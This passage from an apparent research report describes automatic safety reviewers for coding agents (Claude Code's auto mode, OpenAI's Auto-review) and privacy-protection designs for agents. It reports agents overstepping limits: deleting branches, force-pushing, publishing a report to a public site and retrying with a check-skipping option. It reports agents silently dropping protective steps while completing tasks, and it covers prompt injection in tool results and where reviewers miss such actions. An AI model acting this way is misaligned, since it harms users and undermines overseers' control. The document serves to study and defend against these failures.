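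1. Claude Code applies the fixed rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can forbid an action, allow it or require a question to the user. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
2. Exempt actions go ahead. Reading and searching files changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder are also exempt, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control and because reviewing each one would slow down routine coding. A few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, do not get this exemption.
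3. A fast filter judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It answers with a single token, to block or to allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the reviewing model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This slower review clears most of the false alarms.
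5. If the slower review also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a refusal, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The original design included the reason. Since version 2.1.208, most sessions get only the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier".
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If the user approves the next request, auto mode resumes.

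In an unattended session there is nobody to ask, so the original version ended the run when it reached the limit. The current version lets the agent keep working without the blocked action. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also weakens the limit, which Anthropic had presented as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer takes the script's contents into account. More than 20 default rules describe effects to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, sending internal data outside, disabling logs or skipping a review of shared code. The reviewer then checks whether the user authorised that particular effect. "Clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.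 The reviewer is this strict because one of Anthropic's agents had misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository.

Users can add limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the automatic reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. Unlike a fixed rule, however, such a limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long session, because the reviewer rereads the limits from the conversation each time.

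Some actions should be blocked even when the user asks for them. Anthropic has added a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside address. To run such a command, the user has to leave auto mode or type it themselves. This is a sensible response to the exercise with the emailed prompt, but a model still has to recognise that a command would upload code or secrets.

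### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code sends the reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations and all tool results.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved it. It also hides tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger's address, and the agent obeys. The reviewer can reject this without reading the file, because nothing the user wrote authorises it.

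Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the full transcript, but it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge and gives the agent's account more influence. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since added a safer way to give the reviewer some facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also blocks certain forced deletions whose target came only from earlier output, until the agent writes out the exact path or the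 user names it.

Like Chrome's critic, the reviewer would be unlikely to detect a false account number in an invoice, because it receives neither the PDF nor the supplier's record.

When an agent delegates work, the reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, because inside the subagent the instructions would look like the user's own. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion in their study of linked agents. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer also examines its actions and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

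### The first measurements

In its early 2026 tests, Anthropic used 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

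The 17% is about nine cases out of 52. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. At the measured rates, auto mode would stop about 41 of the dangerous actions and block about 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so roughly half of the actions it blocked would be harmless. The fast filter alone would stop about 47 dangerous actions but block nearly 850 harmless ones. Because the 17% miss rate is uncertain, auto mode could miss from about 5 to 15 of the dangerous actions.

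When dangerous actions are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the actions blocked. If only five in 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would stop four of them and also block 40 harmless ones, or ten false alarms for every dangerous action stopped. A false alarm usually does little harm, though, because the agent can try another way and the user may never hear of it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the recorded history, and the reviewer treated the user's remark as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

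Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reads every request.

### Auto mode compared with people

Few people seem to read every request carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

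The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired person therefore adds little as a second check, at least on commands like these.

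The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have clicked faster than an engineer working on a live database would. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The commands were obviously dangerous, which favours auto mode, and Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support making auto mode the default. The gap is so wide that these problems probably don't reverse it for blatantly dangerous commands, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an attentive professional performs.

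Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret because users choose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. In sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model checked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he touches production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Sessions like his would make manual approval look worse even if it worked just as well as auto mode.

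Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

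Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes several problems in building an automatic reviewer. Stepping in when the agent writes a risky change may block harmless drafts, while waiting until the change runs leaves fewer chances to stop it. The reviewer also has to obtain informed consent without constantly interrupting a task that lasts for days.

### Requests with an unclear scope

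Deliberately unclear requests produced a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many things it could match and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

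Fixed rules determined what the user had authorised in each request. For example, "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs for that ticket, and other people had jobs with very similar names. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on simulated systems in auto mode.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something outside the authorised set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

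The exemption for file edits explains part of this. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file in the project folder that listed the jobs or stored items. The reviewer never received these edits, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was just using the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade anything. Real companies seldom keep the record of running jobs in an editable project file, so this gap probably matters less for them than it did in the test. But the reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did receive, or 70.3%.

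Ji and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their test is limited because it covered only one model, 78 of the 115 misses came from deleting stored files, and a language model judged each action. The judging model agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

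| Dangerous actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial data thefts | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Blatant commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Unclear requests, actions the reviewer received | 70.3% |
| Unclear requests, all actions | 81.0% |

These tests used different versions of auto mode, so small differences in their results mean little. Overall, the results fit Anthropic's account of what the reviewer missed in its own testing and use. The reviewer is good at spotting actions that look dangerous in themselves, but it often misses actions that are wrong only because the target belongs to someone else or the user meant something narrower. Anthropic has since added default rules for some of these cases, including one against commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the user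 named.

Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. It therefore discourages the most useful check on an unclear request, which is to ask the user which job they mean.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature runs only when the agent needs to do something its sandbox would block, such as reaching a new website or changing a file outside the project. The reviewer is another Codex agent, which can use read-only actions to look up missing facts but rarely does.

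| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| When a review happens | For most actions other than lookups and project edits | When an action would cross the sandbox boundary |
| Tool results | Withheld from the reviewer | Included where relevant |
| The agent's own words | Withheld | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the turn ends |
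| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The last row does not show that Auto-review is better, because real and artificial cases may differ greatly in difficulty.

Tool results could help Codex's reviewer work out who owns the job "abc123", which Anthropic's reviewer often can't do. But reading them also exposes Codex's reviewer to any instructions planted in them. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer correctly refused 99.3% of artificial injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter.

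Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

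In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This measures agreement with users more than accuracy. OpenAI says that tired users approve commands they don't understand, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed.

If a user disagrees with a refusal, they can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if policy doesn't let users override the refusal.

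Testers have found ways past both companies' reviewers, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Both companies suggest monitoring the model's reasoning alongside the reviewer.

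### After a failure or a refusal

Agents often misbehave when something has just gone wrong. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another case from the company's records, a safety check stopped a software release and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. Both agents were still trying to finish the job, and neither had a malicious instruction.

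Both companies therefore send the agent more than a bare refusal. Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and to ask the user unless it can continue with a materially safer alternative. OpenAI reports that its agents found an acceptable way forward after more than half of refusals.

An ordinary error message has no such instruction, and *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to one. It tested seven models on 12 tasks, each of which required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it or validating access before querying a database. In some runs it made the protective step fail, as might happen when a scanning service is overloaded.

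When faults targeted the protective step, the agent dropped the protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs. When faults were placed at random, it did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so someone who checked only the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

A third of the runs with no fault also lacked the required protection, because some models ignored it from the start. GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, whereas DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. Many of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Clearer information didn't reliably help. In a second experiment, agents carried on in 68 runs after receiving a trustworthy check result showing that the protection was missing.

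Ma and colleagues therefore enforce the requirement outside the agent, an approach they call ARGUS (unrelated to the kernel-level system of the same name). Just before an upload, for example, ordinary software checks that a valid scan exists for that exact file and destination, regardless of which tool did the scanning. In a further 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred where this enforcement was off.

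Blocking unsafe steps often left the task unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of its tasks if the software only blocked unsafe steps, and 64% if it also explained which safe alternatives were available. For DeepSeek Flash, the share completed with protection rose from 78% to 100%. These results support giving the agent a useful reason with each refusal, but Claude Code has moved to a fixed phrase in most sessions.

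An unclear reply can be harder to handle than a plain failure. If the payment tool times out, the invoice assistant doesn't know whether the money has gone. Paying again could pay the supplier twice, while giving up could leave the bill unpaid. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tested 15 agent setups on 12 tasks that change something. The agents reached the goal in 70 of 180 attempts (39%) when replies were clear and in 81 of 360 (23%) when a reply was ambiguous in this way.

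The best agents' success rates fell the most, with one going from 11 successes in 12 attempts to 11 in 24. Repeated actions were not the main cause of the drop. In 157 runs the first attempt had worked without the agent knowing, and at most 17 of those runs could have involved a duplicate. An agent can avoid both mistakes by first checking the state of the account, if it has a tool for that.

### Which actions can be undone

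An action that review misses does less harm if someone can reverse it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these judgements from limited information, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control keeps old copies. Agents that mostly send messages or move money would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

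Whether an action is reversible depends on more than the tool used. A developer can restore an edited file if version control has a copy of the earlier text, but a command that resets the project destroys any unsaved work. Auto mode therefore blocks such resets by default, on the assumption that they would lose work. It also blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Ma and colleagues point out that a copy preserves the original only if it is made before the file is changed, though a copy made afterwards also looks like a backup.

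Reversing an action doesn't always undo all the harm. A company can cancel a leaked key, but it can't take back what someone has already downloaded with it, and deleting a message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

Users already divide their attention in roughly this way. According to Vorwerck, the engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks each comment on a colleague's code before Claude sends it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve any Slack messages or emails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

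Asking people to approve only irreversible actions seems a better use of their time than asking them about every command. If 0.8% were typical, 10,000 actions would include about 80 irreversible ones, which a person might manage to read properly. Fixed rules can pick out many of these by tool, such as every payment or outgoing email, without relying on a model's judgement.

Even then, people who get frequent approval requests can stop checking them carefully. A finance manager who had to confirm every payment by the invoice assistant would soon approve them out of habit. The payment rule described earlier, which requires approval only for new suppliers and changed account numbers, would produce far fewer requests, and a request about a changed number could show the old and new numbers side by side.

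## Deciding which personal information an agent may share

An email is harder to check than a payment, which a finance manager can check by comparing two account numbers. Even when every recipient and tool is legitimate, one sentence in the email may reveal something a recipient should not know.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recruitment. A recruiting coordinator asks her agent to email an engineering manager about the current job applicants, using a document and a recent email thread. She asks for a complete and precise message that keeps the source's wording. The material includes a note that one applicant disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour during his background check. The agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, put the note in the email.

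Nobody attacked this agent. It had permission to read the material and write to Ethan, so a check on tools or destinations would have let the email through. Information-flow labels could have stopped it, but only if someone had labelled that note separately from the rest of the file.

### The five elements of contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, privacy is different from secrecy, and sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people disclosed it. Julian disclosed his record for a compliance review that Ethan has no part in.

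*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a flow of personal information using five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, which include its purpose and any conditions.

Suppose a supplier asks the invoice assistant why a payment is late. The assistant has read in the mailbox that the employee who approves invoices is in hospital, and it tells the supplier this.

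| Element | Paying the bill | Explaining the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the company | The assistant, for the company |
| Recipient | The company's bank | A supplier |
| Subject | The supplier being paid | The employee |
| Type of information | Account number and amount | Her stay in hospital |
| Terms of transmission | For making this payment | None that she agreed to |

The payment is proper but the explanation is not, and changing one element can reverse either judgement. For example, the employee's manager could properly tell the personnel department about her absence, and the assistant would be wrong to give one supplier's account number to another supplier.

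*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact test, in which a flow of information is appropriate if at least one norm allows it and no norm forbids it. The message about the hospital therefore fails even if the company has no written rule against it, because no norm allows it.

### How often current agents overshare

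Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, each pairing a model with a harness, on 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The table shows six of the agents. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have it.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
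| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents do the work well, so competence doesn't explain the differences between them. The harness also affects leakage. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

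These rates are much higher than would be expected in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues had a language model reword each request to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. That selection may also have biased the results against GPT-6 Astra, a related model.

The agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to recognise data that looks sensitive in any context, but to do worse when the sensitivity depends on who is reading.

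*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios. Some scenarios placed private items next to the ones the task needed, some contained vague requests such as "summarise my list", and some had a recipient who should not receive the usual content. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included all the required information in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included all the required information in 96.6%. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that provoke leaks, and they advise using the figures to rank agents, not to estimate leaks in real use.

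An agent can also achieve a low leak rate by refusing tasks. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leak rate by the share of scenarios the agent attempted. One agent leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its corrected rate is 0.188 / 0.581, or about 32%. Three simple interventions reduced corrected rates by 33 to 36 percentage points and improved utility, so at least some of this oversharing is easy to prevent.

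### AirGapAgent: selecting the data first

An agent cannot leak what it never received. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, applied this principle, known as data minimisation, by dividing the work between two language models:

1. The user describes a task, such as booking a table for dinner.
2. A minimiser model reads the task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction. It selects the facts that the task needs, perhaps a name and a phone number.
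3. A second model talks to the restaurant and has only those facts.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the system can refer the question to the user.

Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimiser. Bagdasarian and colleagues wanted this separation because an outside party can lie about the context, for example by inventing an emergency in which the user's medical history would seem relevant.

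The design was tested on eight tasks, using 20 invented people with 26 facts about each. The table shows results from early 2024 for the tasks and facts where the right answer was fairly clear.

| Model | Design | Appropriate facts shared | Private facts leaked, plain question | Private facts leaked, deceptive question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | One model with all the data | 98.9% | 5.6% | 54.8% |
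| | AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | One model with all the data | 79.6% | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 3.0% | 13.2% |

The improvement is very large against deceptive questions but small against plain ones. On plain questions, utility also fell by 10 percentage points with Gemini Ultra, because the minimiser sometimes withheld facts the task needed.

The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. When it received only the general area, such as "recommendations", the share of private facts that AirGapAgent protected from plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The test data was also unusually tidy, since every fact had its own labelled field. A minimiser for the invoice assistant would have to find the facts in emails, where one paragraph might contain both the reason a payment is late and the name of the hospital.

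Gemini Ultra also produced the answers that counted as correct, and the researchers then checked them by hand. According to one answer, a job applicant may properly share holiday preferences because an employer might need them to plan shifts.

### Form-filling assistants

In August 2024, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AirGapAgent, studied the narrower problem of assistants filling in online forms, such as a bank account application. The forms included some fields the user did not need to answer. Each field is either filled or blank, so mistakes are easy to count.

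The simplest assistant was a single model instructed to leave inappropriate fields blank. The others had a separate supervisor that judged each field, and the model filling in the form never saw the fields the supervisor rejected. The most elaborate supervisor first wrote an "information flow card" listing the elements of contextual integrity, then decided whether the flow was appropriate.

In the table, leakage is the share of fields that the assistant filled but should have left blank. Utility is the share of necessary fields that it filled correctly.

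| Design | Gemini Ultra: leakage / utility | Mistral Small: leakage / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 21% / 79% | 77% / 72% |
| Supervisor that answers yes or no | 3% / 82% | 38% / 84% |
| Supervisor that gives reasons | 2% / 79% | 27% / 79% |
| Supervisor with a flow card | 1% / 86% | 6% / 81% |

With Gemini Ultra, most of the benefit came simply from having a separate supervisor. The card helped the weaker model much more, apparently because that model needed to be guided through the question. A Gemini Ultra assistant with no privacy measures filled 93.7% of fields correctly, so even the best design lost some utility.

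These leak rates are far below those that Guo and colleagues measured on much newer models, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An agent filling in a form handles one requested fact at a time, whereas an agent writing a summary has to notice by itself that a sentence it is about to copy discloses personal information.

### AgentSCOPE: checking every stage

All of these tests examine what finally leaves the agent. Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSCOPE*, checked the earlier stages as well. Their benchmark has 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can use her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, she asks it to tell her manager that she is ill. The information moves in four stages:

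1. Instruction: Emma writes her request, which may contain more than the agent needs.
2. Query: the agent searches her calendar, contacts and email, perhaps too broadly.
3. Response: the tools reply. Her contacts supply the manager's details, but the calendar also returns fertility appointments and the mailbox returns messages about IVF.
4. Output: the agent writes to the manager.

Ngong and colleagues record the five elements of each transfer in a "privacy flow graph". A language model then judges each transfer against a list of what was appropriate for that scenario.

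Ngong and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found a violation in the final output in 24–40% of scenarios. When they counted violations at every stage, 82–94% of scenarios had at least one. Most violations arose in Emma's instructions and the tools' responses, and comparatively few began in the output.

If the agent tells the manager only that Emma is ill, its message passes a check on the output. But details of her fertility appointments have already gone to the company that runs the model, and they remain in the agent's context, where a later step could use them. The agent may also have left them out of the message by chance. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code kept every protected fact private in 67.5% of tasks on the first run, but in only 54.0% on all five runs.

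Tracing the flow also helps a developer find the right repair. In Emma's case, a calendar tool that returned only busy times would keep the appointments out of the context. AirGapAgent wouldn't solve this completely, because its minimiser has to read all the user's data to choose from it.

The figure of 82–94% depends more on the test's design and the choice of judge than on how the models behave. Ngong and colleagues wrote Emma's instructions and placed sensitive items where a careless agent would come across them. For GPT-5, a simple keyword search found violations in 53% of scenarios, while the language model judge found them in 82%. They argue that keywords miss violations that depend on context, which is plausible. But with only one fictional user, the exact rate matters less than where the violations begin.

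### GAAP: enforcing the user's decisions outside the model

AirGapAgent and the form-filling supervisors still rely on a model's judgement. Stanley and colleagues built an execution environment called GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), in which the user decides and ordinary software enforces the decision. Each permission concerns one piece of data and one outside party, such as "the airline may have my passport number". Checking in for a flight goes like this:

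1. The user asks the agent to check in but leaves private details out of the request. GAAP keeps those in its own store and shows the model only their names, such as "date of birth".
2. As in CaMeL, the model writes its plan as a short program, using the names in place of the values.
3. GAAP runs the plan and tracks the private values with information-flow labels.
4. Before a call to an outside service, GAAP works out who would receive the data. An annotation for each tool provides this information, for instance that an email also reaches the person in the "to" field.
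5. GAAP looks up the user's earlier decisions. If there is none for this data and this party, it asks the user and can remember the answer.
6. GAAP logs the disclosure. If the user later wants to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP uses the log to warn that it may contain the passport number.

GAAP treats the company that runs the model as an outside party too, so the model can read a private value only with the user's permission. Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model read permitted results and write a new plan.

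Stanley and colleagues guarantee that the agent cannot send private data to a party the user has not approved, even if an attacker controls the model completely. When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues, so an attacker cannot learn anything from whether the agent stopped. The guarantee depends on correct annotations, which Stanley and colleagues expect an open-source community to write and check. The guarantee excludes anything private that the user types into the request, and it covers only confidentiality, so it does not prevent false payments.

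In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks, and none got data past GAAP. Two alternatives rely on a language model, one to judge each call and the other to write a policy in advance. Each failed on at least some tasks against five of the seven attacks.

GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, and about 10% fewer on AgentDyn, whose tasks require more improvisation. Some failures occurred because the model had written instructions for situations it had not yet seen. In one task, the plan prohibited repeating a purchase, so the agent did not try again when the shop required a one-time code and a second attempt.

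| | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running both benchmarks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

GAAP also interrupts the user with questions, averaging 1.5 per task over 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it did not remember earlier answers. But 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, so remembered answers applied unusually often. Someone with more varied work would face more questions and more approval fatigue. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests simulated a user who approves everything. Such a user would complete just as many tasks but would get little privacy from GAAP.

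In terms of contextual integrity, a GAAP permission specifies the type of information and the recipient but not the purpose. If a user lets the agent give an airline their date of birth for check-in, the agent may also give it to the airline for a marketing survey, unless the user chose to allow it "just once".

### Norms that differ between people

Contextual integrity relies on widely shared norms, but people sometimes disagree about what those norms are. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked eight people which of 51 kinds of information were necessary for each of 14 kinds of form. They accepted an answer only if nobody disagreed, which left about a third of the combinations as "unsure". Laws on health, education and tax settled some of these, but most remained open.

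Where a law applies, software can check an agent's actions against it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does this by describing the actions with the same five elements and using a language model to judge whether they comply with privacy regulations. But no regulation specifies whether an assistant may tell a hotel about a guest's personal preferences. Guo and colleagues had classed some such preferences as private, but their human checker disagreed because hotel staff could use them to give better service.

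In such cases, an agent could learn from the user's earlier decisions. Flemings and colleagues built ARIEL, a system that checks whether an earlier decision logically settles a new one. For example, if a user let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, then the bank may also have part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles the question, ARIEL asks the user.

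Flemings and colleagues compared this with giving a language model the same past decisions and letting it judge freely. On requests the user would approve, ARIEL reduced the error in F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong approvals, by up to 40.6%. It worked with as few as 20 past decisions. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a person's privacy concerns from their old comments on the website Hacker News. This avoids asking the person questions, but some people would object to that use of their comments, and those who care most about privacy may have written few.

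ARIEL and GAAP both rely on the user's preferences, even when the information is about someone else. ARIEL assumes that the user is the subject of the data, and GAAP asks the user, so neither would find out what Julian or the employee in hospital wants. Maya may be relaxed about sharing her own records, but Julian may not want his misdemeanour disclosed. For third parties, general norms are a safer default than the user's preferences.

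### Unclear consent

Maya's request for a complete email in the source's wording is better read as asking for a thorough account of what Ethan needed to know than as permission to include the note. Even her explicit permission would not have been enough, because the background check was not hers to share with him.

When a request is vague, the agent can ask the user, but the answer is only useful if the question is specific. Stanley and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to email some review scores. Without annotations, GAAP would have to ask whether it may share everything in the file system with everyone the email server can reach. Annotations let it ask instead whether it may send the contents of "feedback.txt" to one address. The user can answer this narrower question if they remember what the file contains.

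Consent can also go out of date. GAAP identifies a file by its location, so a permission to share "feedback.txt" would apparently still hold after the user typed a customer's complaint about an illness into it. If the agent had added the text from GAAP's private store, the log would show the change, but GAAP does not track changes people make by hand.

### Facts inferred from harmless ones

Withholding a fact does not keep it private if the agent or the recipient can work it out. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address containing a first and last name reveals the name, and often suggests the person's gender and ethnicity. When they tested AirGapAgent with deceptive questions, the minimiser withheld the user's gender from the agent in 73% of cases where it was private, but the agent declined to state it in only 39%. So in at least a third of these cases, the agent answered without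 having been given the user's gender.

GAAP's labels carry over to facts that the plan infers, so if the plan calculates an age from a date of birth, GAAP checks the user's permissions before sending the age anywhere. The labels cannot control what a recipient works out from several permitted facts. A colleague who is allowed to see that Emma is busy every second Tuesday morning, and who also receives her travel bookings, might guess that she is visiting a clinic. Calendars and bookings are also among the things that agents leak most readily.

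The invoice assistant could cause the same problem with an ordinary list of upcoming payments. Each supplier's name and amount might be harmless, but if one supplier is an insolvency law firm, anyone who receives the list could conclude that the company is in financial trouble. An employee who knows about the lawyers might catch this before the list goes out, but neither AirGapAgent nor GAAP checks for it.

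## Protecting data on the provider's servers and in the agent's memory

Whatever an agent reads also reaches the company that runs the model, a recipient users rarely think about. When the invoice assistant opens a contract, the text goes to the provider's servers even if the assistant runs in a sandbox on the user's own computer.

The provider may promise not to store the text it receives, but Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why outsiders have generally been unable to check such promises. A software update can add routine logging that accidentally captures private text. Equipment that decrypts incoming traffic may record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot. Administrators can usually log in to live servers during an outage, so criminals try to steal their credentials.

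Messaging apps avoid these problems with end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company that carries them, but a language model needs readable text. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, or split a computation among companies so that none of them sees the data. They can handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature. But *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, estimates that a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than these jobs do. Some providers therefore decrypt the data, but only in a place that their own staff are not supposed to be able to access.

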